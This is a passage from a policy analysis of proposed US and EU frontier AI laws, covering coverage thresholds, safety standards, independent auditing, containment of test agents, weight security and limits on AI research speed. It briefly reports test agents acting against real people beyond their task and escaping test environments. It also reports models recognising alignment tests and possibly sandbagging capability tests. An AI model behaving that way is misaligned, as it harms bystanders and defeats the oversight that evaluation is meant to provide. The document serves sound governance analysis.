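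Computing also gets cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold. If the price of an operation halves every two years, the $140 million run costs $35 million after four years. The same threshold can therefore miss efficient models with dangerous abilities and cover large models that are well behind the frontier.

### Tiers by revenue and spending

Several laws add a test of the developer's size, so that the heaviest duties fall on the companies best able to bear them. SB 53 counts a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A federal draft of June 2026 also set the threshold at $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Seven weeks later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) replaced that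 test with tests of both revenue and spending.

| Tier in the July bill | Computation used in training | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Any | Any |
| Large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

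Each tier adds duties to those below it, from publishing a report on each new model to undergoing continuous assessment by an independent verification organisation at the top. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, defended the tiers, saying "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", Ripon Advance reported. The bill requires each company's tier to be recalculated every month. Spending on training, security and evaluation counts however the company's accountants classify it, so a lab cannot drop a tier by treating a training run as a long-term investment.

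These figures are from July, and the version that Rep. Lori Trahan now leads may not keep them. Hashim and colleagues compare the current federal proposals by who tests the models and what standards apply, but they don't give the proposals' thresholds.

Five invented developers show how the tests combine. The revenue and spending figures cover 36 months. Last year's revenue is in brackets because California uses only that figure.

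| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue | AI spending | July FRONTIER bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion ($10 billion) | $30 billion | Very large | Large |
| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million ($60 million) | $12 billion | Large | Frontier developer only |
| Cedar | 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion ($900 million) | $800 million | Frontier developer only | Large |
| Elm | 1.2 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | Frontier developer only | Frontier developer only |
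| Hazel | 8 × 10^25 | $9 billion ($4 billion) | $15 billion | Not covered | Not covered |

Birch is the troubling case because it escapes continuous outside assessment. It spends more than enough for the top tier but would need 50 times its revenue to qualify. Labs like this are plausible. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion in 2025 before it had sold anything. A lab that keeps its best model for its own use may also have little revenue, and such labs might become more common if developers decide their models are too dangerous to sell.

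The revenue test is presumably meant to protect companies that can't afford compliance, but a company that can spend $12 billion on AI development can afford an auditor. Putting companies in the top tier if they meet either a revenue or a spending threshold would cover Birch, but it would also include a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales if it trained one large model. Using spending alone, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would be simpler. Counting planned spending, as they do, would also help, since a new lab spending $1 billion a month would otherwise take ten months to reach the July bill's top tier.

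Hazel, by contrast, escapes the bill because every tier requires a model above 10^26. A rich and efficient lab can therefore avoid all of the bill's rules by staying below that threshold. The bill also applies a large developer's safety framework only to its frontier models, which would leave out the weaker model in Ball and Ramakrishnan's biology example.

### Affiliates and foreign developers

Without a rule on affiliates, Birch could divide its $12 billion among thirteen subsidiaries and keep each under $1 billion. The July bill adds affiliates together, but its definition of an affiliate looks faulty. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. SB 53 covers both direct and indirect control, and the federal drafters probably meant to do the same. The definitions also don't specify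 how much ownership amounts to control, so a cloud company with a large minority stake in a lab would probably count as separate. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be rare because there are few frontier companies and any reshuffling would be obvious. Banking regulators already use tests of common control for the same purpose.

Foreign developers matter because the best models with published weights are Chinese. The July bill applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". In American law, foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries, so the bill would cover a Chinese lab that sells access to Americans but probably not one that serves only Chinese customers.

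The upper tiers may not cover foreign labs as reliably. The bill counts AI spending only if the developer paid or incurred it in interstate or foreign commerce, and a Chinese company's payments to a Chinese data centre might not qualify. A lab as big as Alder could then stay in the lowest tier while its American competitors had the full set of duties. Congress could fix this by counting a developer's worldwide spending once it makes a model available in the United States.

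Collecting fines from a company with no American assets would still be hard. The EU applies its law to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and generally requires those outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The representative at least gives the regulator a point of contact. But if the developer has published the model's weights, American firms can run the model without dealing with the developer again, and a law meant to cover the model would have to regulate those firms instead.

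### Modified models

Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and trains it further with 10^24, less than 1% of the original amount. The July bill's definition of a frontier model counts the computation used for both the original run and later changes, so the modified model is well above the threshold. It is less clear whether the company becomes a frontier developer, because the bill defines one as an entity that has trained a frontier model using the required computation, and this company used only a tiny part of it.

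If every company that modifies a model counts as a developer, anyone who adjusts a large open model for a law firm or a hospital could owe federal reports, but if none do, a company could remove a model's safeguards and owe nothing under this law. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computation used to train the original model, which is 4 × 10^25 operations for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26. That protects ordinary businesses, but removing safeguards takes very little computation, so the most worrying modifications fall far below the threshold. A better rule might depend on what the modification does, and treat a company that deliberately removes safeguards as the developer of the resulting model.

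Changes made by the original developer are easier to deal with. Under the July bill, releasing a model's weights or letting customers retrain the model can count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new report. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the detailed criteria.

### Who should move the thresholds, and which way

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Toner and Fist distinguish a "thin" frontier, which includes only models with unprecedented abilities or scale, from a "thick" one that also includes models somewhat behind. Both advance as the technology improves, so a threshold that tracks either of them should rise. A threshold meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger should fall as training becomes more efficient. Toner and Fist preferred to follow the frontier, because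 the main task in 2023 was to help governments understand what was coming. The argument for covering dangerous models behind the frontier is stronger since Mythos, because equally capable models will eventually be cheap to train.

The July bill combines the two aims awkwardly. It requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to consider advances in efficiency, which would usually be a reason to lower the compute threshold. But the bill allows the Under Secretary only to raise that threshold. Reviews would take place at least every two years. At Epoch AI's rate, an equally capable model would need an eighth of the computation after two years.

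A threshold that can only go up prevents an ambitious agency from gradually extending its authority to small companies that Congress meant to leave alone. It also lets investors know that a start-up below the threshold will stay exempt unless it grows. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the rulemaking power "narrow", and the ban on lowering thresholds helps make it so. The ban makes good sense for the revenue and spending thresholds, since inflation alone would otherwise pull in smaller companies.

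Congress could protect small developers by letting the agency raise or lower the computation threshold within fixed limits, say between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, if it gives public notice and publishes its reasons. The European Commission can already amend its threshold in either direction. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature each year, which is more democratic but too slow, because the computation needed to reach a given capability may halve in eight months.

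If only a few efficient models are dangerous, lowering the threshold for everyone would also cover models that aren't. Participants in Toner and Fist's workshops also considered basing coverage partly on a model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities, or on how widely people use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers have a reason not to run a test if a bad result would bring them under regulation. The objection is weaker when the government does the testing, as it does for hacking abilities under the June 2026 executive order.

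The government has to know that a model exists before it can ask to test it. The July bill requires only large developers to register, so neither Elm nor Hazel would have to. A duty to register any model trained with more than 10^25 operations would cover both and cost a developer little, while the expensive duties could depend on spending or on what the government's tests found.

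## Setting a safety standard and testing models against it

Registration lets a regulator know that a model exists, but doesn't set how safe it has to be. A law can let each company write its own safety framework and require the company to follow it, set a minimum that every framework must meet, or have the government set a standard that the models themselves must meet.

### Who writes the standard

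| Law or proposal | Who writes the rules a lab must follow | Who decides whether they are strict enough |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | The developer, within minimum requirements | Federal officials, plus a private assessor for the largest developers |
| ARI blueprint, August 2026 | The developer, above a federal minimum that rises over time | The government |
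| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | The developer, but its models must also meet government standards | The government |

The best argument for California's approach is that nobody yet knows which precautions work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, calls this an evidence dilemma, because rules written too early may lock in methods that fail, while waiting too long leaves people exposed. SB 53 requires the companies to publish the evidence for their own precautions, so that later laws can draw on it.

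Lawmakers should learn more from a dozen companies trying different methods than from one official method, but they will learn little if the companies' frameworks are as vague as most of those that Stelling and colleagues graded. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that without strong outside verification, California may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

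A federal minimum standard would deal with vagueness. The July FRONTIER bill would have directed the Under Secretary to write minimum requirements for frameworks. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, which puts it closer to California's law.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law by the advocacy group ARI, describes the minimum in more detail. It names five areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that act outside human control. For each one, developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they test for the danger, why those tests are sufficient, which results trigger a response, and when they will notify federal authorities. The regulator would review the minimum periodically and could raise it when one company showed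 that a stronger safeguard was feasible.

The blueprint also separates checking whether a developer follows its framework from judging whether the framework is good enough. A private assessor could eventually do the first, but ARI would always leave the second to the government. California's law doesn't require anyone outside the company to judge whether the framework is good enough.

Minimum requirements for frameworks still regulate mainly what a company writes and does. The SAFE draft would test the model itself, so a model could fail even if its maker had followed every procedure. This approach is the closest to how aviation is regulated, and it demands the most from officials, who have to know what a safe model looks like. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. Labs might have replaced their models several times by then, so the standards would have to describe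 dangerous abilities in general terms rather than the weaknesses of particular models.

### How much risk is too much

Under the July FRONTIER bill, a government-licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) would judge whether each very large developer's precautions were adequate. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary*, precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

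Suppose this standard were applied to a model that could cause a disaster killing 10,000 people. American transport officials have valued preventing one death at about $13 million when deciding which safety measures are worth their cost. At that value, the disaster would count as a loss of $130 billion, and a model with a 1% chance of causing it in a given year would have an expected loss of $1.3 billion. If the model were expected to bring $20 billion in benefits that year, it would pass easily. It would still pass with a 15% chance of causing the disaster, because the expected loss would be $19.5 billion.

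The alternative is a fixed limit that applies however useful the model is, such as a chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. A model can pass either test and fail the other, as three hypothetical models show.

| Model | Benefit per year | Chance per year of killing 10,000 | Expected loss per year | Benefits outweigh risk? | Within the fixed limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular assistant | $20 billion | 1 in 100 | $1.3 billion | Yes | No |
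| The same assistant, better protected | $20 billion | 1 in 20,000 | $6.5 million | Yes | Yes |
| Specialist tool with few users | $5 million | 1 in 20,000 | $6.5 million | No | Yes |

Drug approval is a precedent for weighing benefits against risks, but a patient gets both the benefit and the risk of a drug, and can refuse to take it. The benefits of an AI model go mostly to its customers and its developer's shareholders, while a pandemic caused with its help would kill people who had never used it. The July test would also allow a model to be more dangerous if it were more popular.

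Less obviously, the test also fails to require cheap precautions. If the maker of the popular assistant could halve the risk for $10 million, doing so would prevent $650 million in expected losses. But the model passes without the precaution, so the test gives the maker no reason to pay for it, though a court applying ordinary negligence law might well find the omission careless. British safety law avoids this by requiring employers to reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", which means they must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

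A fixed limit on risk protects bystanders better, and other industries have such limits. American nuclear regulators have aimed since 1986 to keep a reactor from adding more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. Airliner designers must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, usually taken to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate these figures from the failure rates of pumps, valves and wires, but nobody can currently show that a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. If a law required such a number, labs would supply one that the regulator could not check.

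A more practical option might be a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states an overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, and a reviewer looks for the weakest claim. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. They suit a young technology because the developer can use the best evidence available at the time, and a gap in the evidence counts against the developer.

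Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI lab with a popular product could easily reason the same way. A safety case also does not determine how much risk is acceptable, so the law would still need a limit. The limit could be a rough one in words, and labs whose risks fell below it would still have to take every reasonably practicable precaution. Benefits would then matter in deciding which precautions were worth taking, but could not excuse a risk above the limit.

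### From threshold to decision: biological weapons

AI help with biological weapons is one of the hazards that labs have studied longest. A safety standard for this hazard needs a threshold, a test, a safeguard and a decision.

The standard first has to define the ability that would change the risk, such as giving substantial help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. It also has to specify what test result counts as "substantial", or two labs could read the word differently.

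The quick knowledge tests that Anthropic found inconclusive do not show whether a model can help a novice apply that knowledge. In a better test, one group of volunteers completes a planning exercise with the model, another does so with only the internet, and experts grade the results. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of this type on Claude Opus 4, participants with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution.

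Small trials leave a lot of doubt. Suppose 5 of 20 volunteers pass the exercise without the model and 10 of another 20 pass with it. The pass rate rises from 25% to 50%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to +54 percentage points, so the model might make no difference or might triple the pass rate. With 200 volunteers in each group, the same pass rates would give an interval of 16 to 34 points. A standard therefore has to specify how large a trial must be and what happens when the result is unclear. After an unclear result, the developer would have to add safeguards if it bears the burden of proving safety, but not if the regulator has to prove danger.

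To safeguard a model, the developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that block them, give fuller access only to vetted researchers, and guard the weights against thieves, who could strip out the other protections. Specialists then try to defeat the safeguards. Even if a filter stops 99% of attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, assuming each attempt is independent. So the standard should also cover how quickly the developer notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

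Somebody has to decide whether to release the model to everyone, release it only to vetted users or hold it back. The decision is more reliable if the developer wrote down beforehand which test results would lead to which choice. ARI's blueprint would require each developer to name an officer responsible for carrying out its own framework.

The table sketches how each kind of standard might handle the four steps.

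| Step | Company writes the standard | Government sets a minimum | Government sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Company picks it and may keep it vague | Company must state it as a test result | Regulator picks it |
| Test | Company picks and publishes its method | Trial must reach a set size and involve outside experts | Regulator runs its own, perhaps classified, test |
| Safeguard | Company judges whether it works | Outsiders must attack it for a set number of hours | It must reach the regulator's pass mark |
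| Decision | Executives decide | A named officer applies conditions published in advance | Regulator can refuse |

A classified test has a further advantage, since developers cannot train a model to pass a test they have never seen.

### Who does the testing

The developer can test its own model throughout training and already has the computers and staff, but it loses money if the model fails the tests. The serious alternatives are independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on, and government evaluators working inside the company, which the SAFE draft proposes.

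| | Developer | IVO hired by the developer | Government evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete | As much as the law guarantees | As much as the law guarantees, plus classified information |
| Main conflict of interest | Wants to release the model | Wants the next contract | Political pressure; jobs at the labs later |
| Capacity now | Large | Small | Small |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Taxpayers, unless the law charges fees |

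**Access.** An outside tester who sees only the finished product will miss a lot. The July FRONTIER bill would let an IVO see a very large developer's unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would have auditors examine the model's internal workings and training, along with the company's allocation of computing power and records of safety decisions. Auditors should also interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

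Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance according to how much an auditor has to take on trust. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend that leading companies adopt soon, auditors see more private information and assess the whole organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even a good audit today depends partly on the company's honesty. An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it stops being valid, with automatic monitoring between audits.

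In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let labs pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results. That rule would prevent outright bribes, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing. Fees that large gave Andersen a reason to keep the client happy even if they did not depend on a favourable audit.

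ARI's blueprint has stronger protections. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the IVOs. No IVO could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. IVOs would also have to rotate, and the law would restrict job moves between examiners and the companies they examine. The revenue cap may be hard to apply in such a small market. An IVO that only assessed five labs of equal size would get 20% of its revenue from each, so a cap below 20% would force it to find other work. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market.

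Good experimental evidence supports changing who picks and pays the auditor. In Gujarat, India, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly moved some factories to a system in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new one, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

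Those auditors were measuring smoke, though, so a second inspector with the same instrument could catch a false reading. Two honest teams testing an AI model may get different results because they asked it different questions. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for ARI's fund, and for having the government assign auditors, than for relying on repeat checks. To catch poor work, Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would audit the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accounting firms after Enron collapsed.

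The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, argues that private independent verification organizations are more agile than a federal regulator. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, as saying the answer is "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition may not favor the most rigorous verifiers, however, because a lab that can choose its own may prefer the most accommodating one.

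Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology), questions whether a private market for testing is needed. Governments usually license private assessors when there is more work than officials can do, as with the many cloud services that federal agencies buy. There are roughly five frontier labs, so government testing might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

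It would still need money. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, compared with $15 million now. If each expert costs $500,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, $100 million would pay for 200 people and $15 million for 30. Even the larger sum is 1% of what the invented lab Alder spends on AI in an average year. Khan expects staffing to limit testing more than computing power does, because running a model costs much less than training it. Most evaluators with the right experience work at labs, which pay far more, and hiring them requires rules on conflicts of interest and on how soon they can return to a lab.

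Government testers can also have accidents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of the institute's own hacking tests took sustained action against real people, beyond what the task called for. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It had resumed most of its work by October. A law that puts evaluators inside labs should hold them to the same security rules as the labs' staff.

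ARI would begin with government examiners alone, because it sees no healthy IVO market today. Later, if there were enough qualified IVOs for a given risk, one chosen by the developer would examine it alongside the government. In a final phase, two IVOs would do most of the examining, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government, and a marked difference between their findings would prompt an investigation. This order is more sensible than requiring labs to hire IVOs that may not exist, as long as Congress pays for the government examiners. An administration could underfund the agency or pressure it to clear a favoured company, but a second, independent examiner would make that harder to hide.

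### Whether the science is too young

In June 2026 OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law. Khan mainly objects that its most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Experts have not agreed on how to measure whether a model might escape human control, or how far AI has begun to improve itself. OpenAI would have CAISI develop these measures with help from the labs. Khan warns that whoever defines the measures largely decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could in practice become a standard set by the industry. OpenAI's plan would also let a lab release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for testing it, so the testing requirement would be least effective when CAISI had the most work.

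Models may also recognise the tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure does not show that the model was sure it was being tested or that it behaved differently as a result, but it makes good behaviour in the test much weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

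At that rate, only 40 of 1,000 test scenarios show what the model does when it does not suspect a test. If it would misbehave in 1% of such cases, there is a 67% chance that testers will see no misbehaviour in those 40. The rate of suspicion also comes from reading the model's written reasoning, and the institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down. Tests of what a model can do, such as the biology trial, are less affected, although a model could deliberately do badly in those too.

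Supporters of regulation reply that other industries had to meet safety requirements before the science was mature. The history mostly bears this out:

- **Drugs.** In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The first modern randomised clinical trial was not published until 1948.
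- **Nuclear power.** The United States began licensing commercial reactors in the 1950s. The first full study of the probability of a reactor accident appeared in 1975.
- **Steamboats.** Congress ordered inspections of boilers in 1838, when engineers still disagreed about why they exploded.

The steamboat law required inspectors to certify that boilers were sound but gave them no test to apply, and boilers kept exploding. In 1852 Congress limited the steam pressure and required inspectors to test each boiler with water at a higher pressure than it would face in service. Deaths fell, although engineers still didn't fully understand why boilers exploded. Drug makers in 1938 also had a crude but useful test, since feeding the medicine to animals would have revealed the poison. The requirements did not have to wait for mature science, but they worked much better when inspectors had a test that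 a dangerous product could fail.

A crude test can also mislead. The makers of the Comet, the first jet airliner, put a section of its cabin through about 16,000 pressure cycles without a failure. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after roughly 1,300 and 900 flights. The engineers had earlier put the test section under much higher pressure, which accidentally made it stronger than the cabins of the aircraft they sold. Tests can similarly overstate the safety of an AI model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested.

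Testing for biological weapons and hacking risks is closer to boiler testing in 1852. The methods are imperfect but can still identify a dangerous model, and a standard could require their use now. Testing for loss of control is closer to boiler testing in 1838, since an inspector asked to certify that a model will never resist its developer would have no basis for judging. For that hazard, a standard can instead require safeguards an inspector can check directly, such as blocking test agents from the internet, keeping complete logs and ensuring that staff can shut the agents down.

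The early tests will sometimes be wrong, so the regulator must be able to replace them. ARI's blueprint allows technical standards to be relaxed as safety research advances, provided the public's margin of safety never falls. This principle is reasonable, but it will be hard to apply to loss of control because nobody can yet measure the margin for that risk.

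## Rules for models still inside the company

Test agents often run on unreleased models, so a rule that takes effect at release comes too late to govern them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so such a rule would not have applied to the model for about seven months after training.

Labs now use much of that time for research. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that AI wrote 80% of the company's code. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If a flawed model writes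 the code that trains its successor, the flaw may spread before anyone outside the company has examined either model. A thief can also copy a model before release, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

### Assessment before internal deployment

The SAFE AI Act draft has the strictest rule on internal use. Government evaluators inside the company would test each model before internal deployment and again before release, according to Hashim and colleagues.

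The July version of the FRONTIER Act dealt with internal use mainly through the developer's own framework. Its *Section-by-Section Summary* says that a large developer's framework must cover decisions about internal use, and that the developer must report catastrophic risk from that use. An independent verification organisation would also continually assess whether a very large developer's framework and precautions were adequate. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or internal use. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to address internal use in their frameworks, and to send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. Dario Amodei's proposed federal law would require an assessment whenever a developer starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and would let testers block internal training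 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*).

All of these rules have to define when internal deployment begins, which is difficult because nobody can test a model without using it, and a model in training changes every day. One workable definition would depend on what the model can access. Testers could use it freely on isolated computers, but the lab would need to complete an assessment before the model could change the company's code or start its own experiments. An evaluator could then compare the date of the assessment with the date the model first received those permissions. A lab could falsify its records, but it would struggle to hide a new model used by hundreds of engineers from an evaluator who worked among them.

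### Secure test environments

A containment duty would require a lab to keep a model under test off any computer it has no permission to use. The July FRONTIER bill apparently had no such duty. The bill's summary lists the security of weights, incident response and internal use among the subjects of a framework, but not isolating tests. Developers would have had to report a loss of control as an incident, so the bill dealt with escapes mainly after they happened.

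Rep. Suhas Subramanyam tried to change this in August 2026 by pushing for containment language. According to Kelley, he wanted a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Rep. Sara Jacobs later cited models that "break out of test environments" as a reason for the SAFE AI Act, in a statement from her office.

An AI rule could borrow its wording from biology laboratories, which grade containment from level 1 to level 4 according to how dangerous the microbe is. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous microbes must also register with the federal government and admit its inspectors. The AI rule could set the level of isolation before each test, based on how well earlier versions of the model did at hacking. At the top level, the computers would have no physical connection to the outside world.

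Compliance would be easier to check than the safety of the model itself. An inspector could try to reach an outside address from within the test environment, read the logs, and order an unannounced shutdown and time it. But a realistic hacking test needs a realistic target. A lab can build an imitation network, but this costs money and may give a misleading picture of what the model could do on the real internet.

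### The European research exemption

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act already imposes some of these duties. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

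The text also supports the opposite view. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to gather data, which sounds like a planned trial rather than an escape. The exemption would not protect a test on a model already on sale, so whether it applies in a particular case could depend on which model was running.

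An American drafter can avoid the problem by stating in the definitions that the duties apply during development and testing.

### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without obeying any rule that binds the developer. The state laws and the July FRONTIER bill therefore require large developers to cover weight security in their frameworks. Article 55 of the EU's Act requires adequate protection of the model and the physical equipment it runs on. FedScoop reported that the draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June would also have had the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, evaluate the security of model weights.

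None of these texts specifies how capable a thief the lab must be able to stop. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels, from stopping amateurs to stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A rule could require higher levels for more dangerous models.

Some protections are simple enough to put into a regulation, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it in 27 minutes. If the lab limited all outgoing traffic from those computers to 100 megabits a second, copying the full file would take at least 44 hours, giving security staff a fair chance of noticing. The lab could still serve customers, since a million words of text a second would use only about half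 that capacity. A thief could shorten the copying time by compressing the file, so the limit would slow theft but not make it impossible.

An inspector can check such a limit directly, but the best test of the whole system is to hire skilled attackers and see how far they get. Most of the results would have to stay secret. Anthropic's recent experience suggests there is a lot to find. After postponing its next training run, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Many may have been trivial, but Anthropic had scored better than almost all its competitors in earlier comparisons of safety practices.

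### Why anyone would limit the pace

The three duties above leave a lab free to improve its models as fast as it can. The case for limiting that speed rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Amodei says that models cannot yet build their successors without human help but could soon. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that labs should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up.

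If a full safety assessment takes six weeks, testers have plenty of time when a lab trains a new model every six months. But if AI researchers shorten that interval to one month, each model will be out of date before the testers have finished.

Some experts think the worry about recursive self-improvement is overdone. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, as saying the big companies are "all jumping on the ‘recursive self-improvement’ hype train". If the sceptics are right, a limit on the growth of capabilities might hardly restrict the labs, because they would seldom reach it. A limit on computing power would slow research whether or not the danger was real.

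The SAFE draft leaves that choice open. It would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models, and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The wording that Hashim and colleagues quote contains no numbers, and they conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

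### What a speed limit could look like

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of tentative proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the most detailed numbers. The second and third rows of the table use its figures. The figures in the other two rows are invented.

| What the rule limits | Example of a bound | How to check it | Main weakness |
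|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in capability | At most 8 points a year on an index of test scores | Government runs public and secret tests | Scores are uncertain, and labs can train for the tests |
| Computing power for research | At least 70% goes to serving customers and 25% to published safety work | Auditors check what the chips were doing | The total keeps growing |
| Use of new models in research | None until about 9 months after training | Access logs and staff interviews | A lab may use small, newer models that the rule misses |
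| Automation | A person approves every large training run | Signed approvals and planted errors | Approval can become a formality |

A limit on capability could use an index, which combines many test results into one score. If the best model scores 160 and the limit is 8 points a year, then after six months a lab could use a model that scores 164, but it would have to wait another six months to use one that scores 168. If the score is uncertain by 3 points either way, the lab's and the regulator's estimates could differ by 6 points, or nine months of permitted growth. Lifland and colleagues would use an index mainly to decide when to tighten or loosen the limits on computing power.

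**Computing power.** Their two minimums leave at most 5% of a lab's computing power for everything else, including research on making models more capable. A lab that now uses 55% for such research would have to cut it to one-eleventh of that or less. If the lab doubled its total computing power every year, however, 5% would equal the old amount after about three and a half years. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* also estimated that better software had produced roughly half of AI progress over five years, so a cap on computing power limits only part of the growth.

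Auditors would also have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, and the two overlap. To address this, Lifland and colleagues propose requiring the lab to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, which would give it little reason to use that share for work it wanted to hide from competitors.

Computing shares may be a poor first choice because a lab could meet the 70% minimum only by serving many customers. Birch, the invented lab with $12 billion in spending and hardly any sales, would have to find customers quickly or leave most of its chips idle. The minimum might also pressure a lab to sell a dangerous model it wanted to hold back.

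During a **waiting period**, a lab's AI agents could still do research, but only with an older model. Lifland and colleagues add that the wait would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. Anthropic announced a version of this rule on 30 November 2026. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model to make future models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for all labs.

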